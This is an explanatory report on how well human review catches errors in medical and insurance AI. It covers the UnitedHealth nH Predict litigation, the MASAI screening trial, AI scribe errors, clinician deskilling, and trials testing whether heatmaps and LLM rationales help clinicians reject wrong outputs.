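A federal judge in Minnesota let part of the suit against UnitedHealth continue in February 2025, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* case page. Federal Medicare law blocked several state-law claims, but the breach-of-contract claims survived. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions, so the court can consider whether the company kept that promise.

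The *Order* (2026) issued in March by the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve, and how the company's AI Review Board oversaw it. UnitedHealth didn't have to disclose the tool's source code. The magistrate judge also cited a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. That timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but other changes at the company could also have raised the rate. The order explicitly left open whether the tool decides coverage.

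The plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying, among other things. In their *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), they argue that members paid premiums for a review process they didn't receive. If the court accepts this argument, an insurer that replaced human review could owe money even to members whose claims were correctly denied.

As of early December 2026, no court had ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gives the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask to represent all affected members. Under that schedule, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

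### How targets affect a reviewer's independence

A reviewer may have the authority to disagree but suffer for using it. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes how this can happen even without AI. Debby Day, a medical director at Cigna, reviewed coverage requests that nurses had prepared. Each month, Cigna sent more than 70 doctors a spreadsheet comparing their output. It listed four minutes for a request to approve treatment in advance. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took, while Day said it was the most they were supposed to take.

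The reporters worked out a formula that exactly reproduced 87% of the doctors' scores on the spreadsheet. It multiplied the number of cases by the minutes listed for each, then divided by the time worked. A doctor who worked eight hours and closed 120 cases listed at four minutes each would score 100%. If she spent ten minutes on each case, she would close 48 and score 40%. Cigna put Day on an improvement plan that required a score of at least 70% and warned her that she could lose her job.

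The score did not count the mistakes Day caught, some of which were serious. In one case, a nurse had recommended refusing a neck ultrasound as unnecessary, but the patient had a hip injury and the ultrasound was for the hip. Day asked how often appeals overturned the doctors' decisions, but she said nobody would tell her.

Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said the spreadsheet was inaccurate. It also argued that rewarding speed wouldn't encourage denials, because approving a claim is quicker. Another former medical director said denials were quicker, because the nurses supplied wording that a doctor could simply accept. Either way, speed targets reward doctors for choosing the answer that takes less work instead of checking the nurse's recommendation.

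How doctors' pay was set is also disputed. In a 2019 email, Day's manager wrote that the number of cases handled was one factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna said pay did not depend on denials or on the time taken per case. Both statements could be technically true, because the number of cases is a different measure, but a doctor can handle more cases in the same working day only by spending less time on each.

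naviHealth reportedly set a more direct target. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, an investigation by the health news site STAT found that managers wanted staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, an employee who extended one stay would need to shorten others. In either case, managers would be judging reviewers by how closely they agreed with the software, which defeats the purpose of having them review it.

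The court has ordered UnitedHealth to produce documents about how it evaluates, pays and disciplines the staff who recommend how long care should last. These may show whether and how the company enforced the target. Because a doctor can sign a decision without having made it, the documents could matter more to the case than the algorithm's accuracy.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In many European countries, two radiologists read every mammogram, and radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI could reduce the number of second readings. According to Lund University, software marked suspicious areas on each mammogram and gave it a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. Radiologists still decided which women to call back.

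*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) compared this arrangement with ordinary double reading. The main measure was interval cancers, which are not found at screening but are diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports that the trial randomised 105,934 women and that interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it.

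| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Earlier results from the trial showed that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings, or roughly 115 per 100 women instead of a little over 200, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The time saved could differ, because radiologists may spend longer on images the software has marked.

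The trial's main finding is that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse than double reading at preventing interval cancers. The 12% reduction in later diagnoses that ecancer describes is a difference of only 11 cancers and could easily be chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

The evidence for increased sensitivity is statistically stronger (epocrates gives a p-value of 0.031). Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers might have been found at the next screening, when treatment could have been harder. Others might have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so treating them was unnecessary. The trial hasn't shown whether fewer women die with AI screening.

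MASAI is some of the best evidence that people and AI can work well together in routine care, because it randomised a large number of women and counted cancers that both had missed. It doesn't show that radiologists are good at catching the software's mistakes. The arrangement may have worked mainly because the software directed second readings to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, while every woman still had one full reading. The trial also used a single AI product in one country, with fairly experienced radiologists. It did not test a screening service that uses the saved time to make each radiologist read twice as many images.

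### When the machine checks the clinician

At Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi, AI Consult reverses the usual roles, because the LLM checks the clinician's decisions.

Having the AI check the clinician's work changes what happens when the check fails. A rushed clinician who dismisses every alert from AI Consult still gives the care she would have given without it, whereas one who approves an AI's treatment plan without reading it lets every mistake in the plan reach the patient. With AI Consult, the patient's safety doesn't depend entirely on the clinician staying alert while she reviews an AI's work. There are still risks, because she may take less care if she expects the software to catch her errors, or she may follow an alert that is wrong.

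The 2025 study by Korom and colleagues covered 39,849 visits. Diagnostic errors fell by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, but only after Penda had changed the rollout, so a hospital that simply bought the same model might see little benefit. Because OpenAI funded and co-wrote the study, the later randomised trial deserves more weight. That trial did not establish that patients recovered more often.

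Penda compared clinicians on their unresolved red alerts, which encouraged them to read the alerts but could also encourage them to agree with a bad one, much as naviHealth's reported target rewarded agreement with nH Predict. The risk is smaller at Penda because most of the advice seems to have been sound and the company gains nothing obvious from a wrong diagnosis. The risk would grow if the model got worse and managers kept the same measure.

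### Checking notes that AI has written

For many doctors, the most frequent review task is now reading a visit note drafted by an AI scribe. Suppose a doctor has 20 visits of 15 minutes each. Checking every note against its recording would take five hours. Reading the drafts at two minutes each would take 40 minutes, but she would have to check them against her memory of the visits.

AI-drafted notes contain enough errors that reviewing them takes substantial work. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check nearly 13,000 sentences in 450 notes generated from consultation transcripts. About 1.5% of the sentences, or roughly two for every five notes, contained something the transcript didn't support. The clinicians judged that 44% of these errors could affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The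 researchers were testing different models and instructions, so a finished product could do better. They also measured errors before any doctor had edited the drafts.

In a small experiment reported in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), Biro and colleagues had 20 primary care doctors answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. On average, the doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. More than a third of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. The doctors may have been less careful because they knew no real patient would read the replies, but they also weren't under the time pressure of a busy clinic.

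In live care, the evidence comes mostly from what doctors report. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) was a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles. Users of one scribe spent about 10% less time on notes than doctors without a scribe, while users of the other saved no significant time. Users of both said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". The trial didn't compare signed notes with recordings, so it can't show how many inaccuracies doctors missed.

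The number of edits doctors make to AI-drafted notes is an unreliable measure of the drafts' quality. A doctor may leave a draft unchanged because it was perfect or because they didn't read it, and may change a lot only because they dislike the style. A clinic could learn more by having a second clinician compare a random sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits, where patients have agreed to this. Checking 50 notes at 20 minutes each would take about 17 hours. If one signed note in ten had a serious error, the sample would probably contain about five such notes.

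The time an AI scribe saves depends partly on how little the doctor checks its notes. If managers respond to the saving by adding two more patients to each session, doctors may no longer have time for the checks that keep the notes safe.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

Human review also depends on clinicians keeping the skills to notice mistakes. The best-known evidence that AI might erode those skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible adenomas on the screen as the doctor works.

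*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. One explanation is that they had started to rely on the software to draw their attention and searched less carefully without it.

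The study wasn't designed to rule out other explanations. It didn't randomise which doctors were exposed to AI, and the patients, the workload or the kinds of examination could have changed between the two periods. Such a change is more plausible because doctors using AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less than the 28.4% they had found earlier without it. If the only change were that doctors had become worse without AI, those using it would probably have found adenomas at least as often as before. The patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to change a habit.

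Later research hasn't settled the question. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) described the evidence as early-stage and mixed. Most of it comes from theory, simulations and studies at a single point in time, and little from following clinicians for years. The paper distinguishes an experienced doctor who loses a skill from a trainee who never acquires it because AI has always done that part of the work. The trainee's problem may be harder to detect, since there is no earlier performance to compare with.

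Clinicians can also learn from AI. At Penda, clinicians with the tool triggered fewer red alerts over time, which suggests that they were learning from earlier ones, though some may only have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. The results may differ from those in colonoscopy because Penda's clinicians had to make a decision before the software responded. Xu and colleagues similarly hypothesize that thinking first may protect skill. A hospital could study the effect on its own staff by having them work without AI on randomly chosen days and tracking the results over several years. It would have to consider whether patients got worse care on those days.

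### Why review worked in some places and not others

The good and bad cases differ in several ways at once. The entries for Cigna and naviHealth in this table are reports and allegations that the companies dispute.

| | Time | What managers rewarded | How mistakes came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna, PxDx | About a second per claim | Number of cases handled | Appeals, expected from 5% of patients |
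| naviHealth, nH Predict | Not known | Stays close to the software's projection | Appeals by about 0.2% of patients |
| MASAI | At least one full reading per mammogram | No reported target for agreeing with the AI | Researchers counted later cancers |
| Penda | Alerts within seconds, during the visit | Resolving red alerts | Comparison group and independent raters |

The number of cases limits how carefully people can review each one. MASAI reduced human work by dropping second readings where the risk was low, but kept a full human reading for everyone. PxDx also sorted cases, and paying the matching claims automatically was sensible. The reported failure came afterwards, when there were still more remaining claims than doctors could examine. Keeping the doctors' signatures while cutting their review time only makes the process look safer. An institution in that position can instead hire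 more reviewers, automate more low-risk approvals or use the tool less.

A reviewer's formal authority seems to matter less than the consequences of using it. Cigna's medical directors had the power to approve claims, and Penda's clinicians could ignore an alert. A reviewer also needs to know that it won't count against her if she takes longer and correctly disagrees.

The comparison can't show which condition matters most. The insurers save money when a reviewer accepts a denial, while the people running MASAI and Penda wanted to know whether patients did better. Researchers also monitored the two good cases closely, whereas the bad ones became public through journalists and lawsuits. There may be unreported cases of insurers' doctors reviewing carefully and of hospital staff approving AI outputs without reading them.

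Feedback is probably the easiest condition to improve, because it doesn't require slowing down every decision. An insurer could choose 400 denials at random and have independent doctors spend ten minutes reviewing each, about 67 hours in total. The sample would include denials that patients never appealed, and it would estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points.

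## Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

Explanations could help reviewers spot a mistake before they make it, whereas feedback comes afterwards. Explainability means giving users a reason for an output, such as a heatmap, a list of influential factors or a written rationale. If a heatmap shows that a pneumonia warning depended on the patient's collarbone, the doctor can ignore the warning. But this works only if the explanation reflects what drove the output and the doctor can recognise a bad reason.

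### How software produces explanations

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations of AI outputs on medical images. The most common method was Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap. A neural network that reads X-rays contains many filters, each of which responds to some pattern and produces a map of where it occurs in the image. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for pneumonia, say, would change if each filter's response grew slightly. It weights the filters' maps by these amounts, adds them up and colours the X-ray with the result. Another method, SmoothGrad, calculates the influence of each pixel in several copies of the image with random noise added, then averages the results to get a cleaner map.

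According to *Artificial Intelligence in Glioma Imaging* (2019), users may conclude that a prediction is unreliable if the coloured area on an explanation map misses the tumour.

For a model that works from blood results and vital signs, the explanation is often a score for each input's influence. The SHAP method calculates these scores using a formula from game theory. An input's score is the average difference it makes when the software adds it to every possible combination of the other inputs. Suppose a model estimates a patient's sepsis risk at 10% without her lactate or blood pressure, 20% with lactate alone, 16% with blood pressure alone and 40% with both. Lactate adds 10 points if it is added first and 24 if it is added second, so its score is 17. Blood pressure adds 6 or 20, so its score is 13. The scores add up to the full 30-point rise, but they don't show that 14 of those points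 appear only when the model has both inputs.

Software can also explain an output by showing the doctor similar past cases or a counterfactual, meaning the smallest change to the image that would have changed the diagnosis. Other models have the explanation built in. They first identify features a doctor would recognise, then base the diagnosis on them.

An LLM can write out reasons for its answer, but it generates them in the same way as any other text, so they may not describe how it reached the answer. Even step-by-step reasoning that comes before the answer and improves it can omit the factors that determined the answer.

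### When a sensible explanation is wrong

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output. A heatmap can be faithful and still mislead, because it shows where the influential pixels are without showing why they mattered. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues call this the interpretability gap in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024). If a heatmap highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist may look there, find a suspicious feature and assume the model used it. But the model may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark in the same area.

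Some heatmaps mark the wrong place. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) tested several methods on brain scans, using tasks where the researchers knew which regions should matter. SmoothGrad marked the right regions, but Grad-CAM failed. Hospitals therefore can't assume that a popular method is reliable.

Making explanations more medically sensible can create a different problem. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, built explanations for a model that recommends insulin doses. In one case, a patient's blood sugar had risen after his lunchtime dose was lowered. The first version of the explanation listed this as a reason to lower the next dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added rules based on medical knowledge, the explanation listed it as a reason to raise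 the dose. The software's ten most influential factors then included 81% of those that experts considered most important, up from 59%.

But the rules changed the explanation, not the dosing model. If the model was handling that combination wrongly, the new explanation would hide the fault from the doctor.

LLM rationales have a similar weakness. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, gave six LLMs 150 medical exam questions and asked for the clinical concepts behind each answer. When they removed these concepts from the question one at a time and asked again, the answer changed only 23% of the time. For a question about a newborn, one LLM's reasons included her facial abnormalities and heart defect. Removing the heart defect changed its answer, but removing the facial abnormalities did not.

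This test is rough because an LLM may use a fact and still give the same answer without it if other clues point the same way. Some changes may also be due to chance, since the same LLM changed its answer to the newborn question after one of three harmless rewordings. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat an LLM's list of reasons as a record of how it reached its answer.

### What happened when heatmaps exposed a biased model

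Studies of explanations often mix three questions: whether explanations make clinicians trust the AI more, whether they make clinicians more accurate when the AI is right, and whether they help clinicians reject the AI's output when it is wrong. A hospital that relies on human review as a safeguard mainly needs to know whether clinicians reject wrong outputs, and extra trust could make them less likely to do so.

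*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Six more cases came with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps meant to explain the predictions.

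| | Change in accuracy without heatmaps | Change in accuracy with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps did not restore the accuracy clinicians lost with the biased model. Those who saw heatmaps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Even a 7.2-point benefit would have left them about four points less accurate than with no AI.

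The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps showed this bias by highlighting signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

The participants may have thought the heatmap was imprecise, or not known how to read it. The experiment took place outside real care, and they weren't radiologists, who might have been more suspicious of a map that highlighted bones. But many of the people who see an AI output in a hospital aren't imaging specialists either.

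### Melanoma, brain scans and insulin doses

Explanations that name a medical feature might work better than a coloured patch. For the 2024 melanoma study, Chanda and colleagues built a system that checks images for established signs of melanoma, such as grey patterns, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names and outlines the signs it finds. The study had 116 clinicians diagnose moles first alone, then with the AI's diagnoses, and finally with its explanations as well.

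In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) tested an improved version with 76 dermatologists, who saw the AI's diagnoses first without explanations and then with them. Ud Din and colleagues describe a 2024 brain-tumour study by Jin and colleagues in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans without AI, with AI, and with AI plus SmoothGrad heatmaps.

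| Study | No AI | AI alone | AI with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, 2024 | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Melanoma, 2025 | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Brain tumours, 2024 | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Adding explanations produced a statistically significant gain only in the 2025 study. Each dermatologist diagnosed 16 images, so the 2.8-point gain is less than half an image per person. Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. Everyone saw the images without explanations first, so some of the gain could come from seeing them twice. Chanda and colleagues thought this unlikely because doctors are poor at remembering medical images. They suggested that the newer system did better because it was more accurate and showed only its most confident explanation, while the older one showed all of them.

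The average gain doesn't show whether the dermatologists caught more of the AI's errors. In the 753 readings included in the eye-tracking analysis, they agreed with the AI 85.5% of the time without explanations and 87.4% with them. If the AI is usually right, agreeing with it more often raises accuracy even if doctors get no better at spotting its mistakes.

In the 2024 melanoma study, clinicians accepted 63.0% of the AI's wrong diagnoses without explanations and 67.9% with them. This increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the explanations helped. Meanwhile, clinicians' trust in the AI rose by 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by 12%. In the brain-tumour study, 31% of the changes that neurosurgeons made because of the heatmaps were wrong.

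He and colleagues tested both real and false explanations. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases. Their average error, measured against an expert panel, was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's recommended dose and 0.89 with explanations as well. The improvement from adding explanations was not statistically significant. In ten cases, the researchers kept the AI's dose but shuffled the influence scores so that the explanation was nonsense. The benefit of the explanations shrank or reversed, and junior doctors were the most affected.

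The reasons given were false but the recommendation was unchanged, so a doctor who relied on the explanation could be led away from a good dose. This could happen even to a careful reviewer, who should doubt a recommendation whose reasons make no sense. The researchers measured benefit by combining accuracy with confidence, so it isn't clear how much the doses themselves got worse. The study had only eight clinicians and ten cases, so its results are an early warning and need to be replicated.

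### How good the research is

The review of 51 imaging studies shows that researchers have rarely studied whether explanations help clinicians catch errors. For each outcome, the table counts only the studies that measured it explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
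| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The 23 positive results for diagnostic decisions probably overstate the benefit of explanations. One is from the brain-tumour study, in which accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, but nearly all of that gain came from the AI's prediction.

Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of the studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk. About two-thirds of the studies (33 of 51) had ten or fewer clinicians. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a newer paper, has similar problems. Three radiologists read the same scans first without heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, but they might have improved on a second look even without the heatmaps.

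Only four of the 51 studies took place in live or nearly live care, and their results differed. In one, 45 emergency doctors saw heatmaps while checking chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia and did not change their diagnoses. In another, on narrowed neck arteries, diagnosis improved at three centres.

#### Comparison cases

In the review, comparison cases look more promising than heatmaps. Of the two studies with a positive safety result, one showed clinicians similar past cases and the other showed them evidence for and against a diagnosis. Weighing alternatives may make clinicians think harder than looking at a highlighted area does. But both studies came from the same research group and had only 16 and 10 participants. The review's strongest evidence for counterfactuals comes from 118 people who weren't medical experts. Comparison cases are worth testing further, but hospitals shouldn't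 yet rely on them to catch errors.

### Rationales and citations from LLMs

The best recent trial of LLM explanations is *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026). They randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases with no AI, a bare answer from GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or an answer with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a bare answer.

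Some of that gain may have come from better answers, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It got 16 of the 20 cases right with reasoning and 15 without. When the researchers compared only cases in which the AI was equally right or wrong in every group, the reasoning had no significant effect. That comparison used fewer cases, though, and the researchers still found a benefit from the reasoning when they analysed all the cases and adjusted for whether the AI was correct.

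Spitzer and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify the LLM's errors. Their data support this in comparison with a ranked list of diagnoses, where radiologists accepted a wrong first diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time. The evidence that reasoning works better than a bare answer is much weaker, since radiologists accepted 30% of wrong answers that came with reasoning and 25% to 31% of those without it. The reasoning seems to have helped mainly by making them more likely to accept correct answers.

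*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Written explanations increased how often participants followed correct AI advice, from 69.9% to 74.6% of the time. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance.

Many studies can't separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of the answer it comes with. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI*, radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6% when they saw an LLM's diagnoses and reasoning. But the comparison was with radiologists working alone, so the diagnoses might have had the same effect without the reasoning.

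Experience may also matter. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which LLM explanations increased automation bias in lay people, while experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better.

Citations look like a stronger safeguard, because a doctor can check the source. In a dermatology study of CORA, an LLM system that cites its sources, Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each source supported the answer. CORA was right on 93% of the questions for which most of these physicians found a supporting source, and on 66% of the others. Physicians were therefore sensible to give weight to the citations.

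But when CORA was wrong, a source that seemed to support it could mislead physicians. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 decisions when they saw no supporting source, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought a source supported CORA. The study didn't randomise how convincing the sources were, so harder questions may explain part of the gap.

#### Showing the AI's uncertainty

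There is less evidence on the effects of telling clinicians how confident the AI is. In the 2024 melanoma study, the explanations included the AI's confidence, but clinicians trusted its uncertain predictions as much as its confident ones (average trust scores of 6.96 and 6.95). In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, accuracy fell as researchers added confidence scores and then tumour maps to the AI's output. Ud Din and colleagues rated that study as having a low risk of bias.

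The trial of traffic-light signals in Pakistan had a better result, though its errors were planted. A red light may be easier to act on than a percentage shown among other details, but nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

### Whether hospitals should insist on explanations

Some researchers argue that hospitals should focus on validation, because testing a model on many patients can show how often it is wrong even if nobody understands why. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites Ghassemi and colleagues, who argue that common explanation methods may not work for individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation. Doctors already prescribe drugs such as lithium without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective.

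*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. One objection to comparing clinical AI with drugs is that drug trial results usually carry over to other hospitals better than AI trial results do. For example, Google's eye-screening system had trouble with images taken in dim Thai clinics. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a hospital can look for such problems by asking what data the developers used and how they tested the model. An explanation of each patient's result wouldn't necessarily reveal these problems.

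Epic's first sepsis model supports their point. It was a logistic regression, one of the easiest kinds of model to explain, but it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases at Michigan. Knowing that antibiotics were among its inputs was useful, but validation was needed to show how badly the model performed.

#### Finding faults during development

Explanations have helped developers catch errors more than they have helped doctors at the bedside. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. Inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor, so the model could go wrong if the hospital changed its visiting rules. In another case, researchers found that some models for detecting COVID-19 on X-rays relied on the letter that marks the patient's right side.

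Developers can look for a pattern across hundreds of images, then remove the suspicious feature and see whether the predictions change. A doctor usually sees one explanation for one patient and has little time to investigate it. A developer could have noticed the bias from the heatmaps in Jabbour's experiment, even though they did little to help clinicians.

#### Reasons that patients can challenge

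Patients may have a claim to reasons even if explanations don't make doctors more accurate. Suppose an insurer's software recommends ending a woman's rehabilitation because her record lists her as living with a carer. If she actually lives alone, she needs to know that reason to challenge the decision, however accurate the software is overall. A counterfactual explanation would be particularly useful, because she could learn from it that the software would have recommended more days for someone living alone. But a false explanation could lead her to contest the wrong fact.

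Informed consent is a weaker reason to explain every output. Abgrall and colleagues worry that opaque software could take decisions away from patients and doctors. But patients regularly agree to treatment for conditions with no known cause. For many decisions, a patient will care more about the likely benefits and harms of following the AI's advice than about which pixels influenced that advice. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against opaque AI compelling when the AI makes decisions on its own, but not when a clinician uses it as one source of evidence among several.

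Whether to require an explanation depends on its purpose. An explanation used for appeals has to be accurate and specific enough to contest. If a manufacturer presents explanations as a way to catch errors, a regulator or hospital could ask for a trial in which one group of clinicians reviews wrong outputs with explanations and another reviews the same outputs without them. Detecting an increase from 40% to 50% in the share of wrong outputs rejected would take roughly 390 reviews in each group, or 39 clinicians reviewing ten outputs each. The trial would need more clinicians if some were consistently better than others at spotting errors. It should also measure how many correct outputs clinicians reject.
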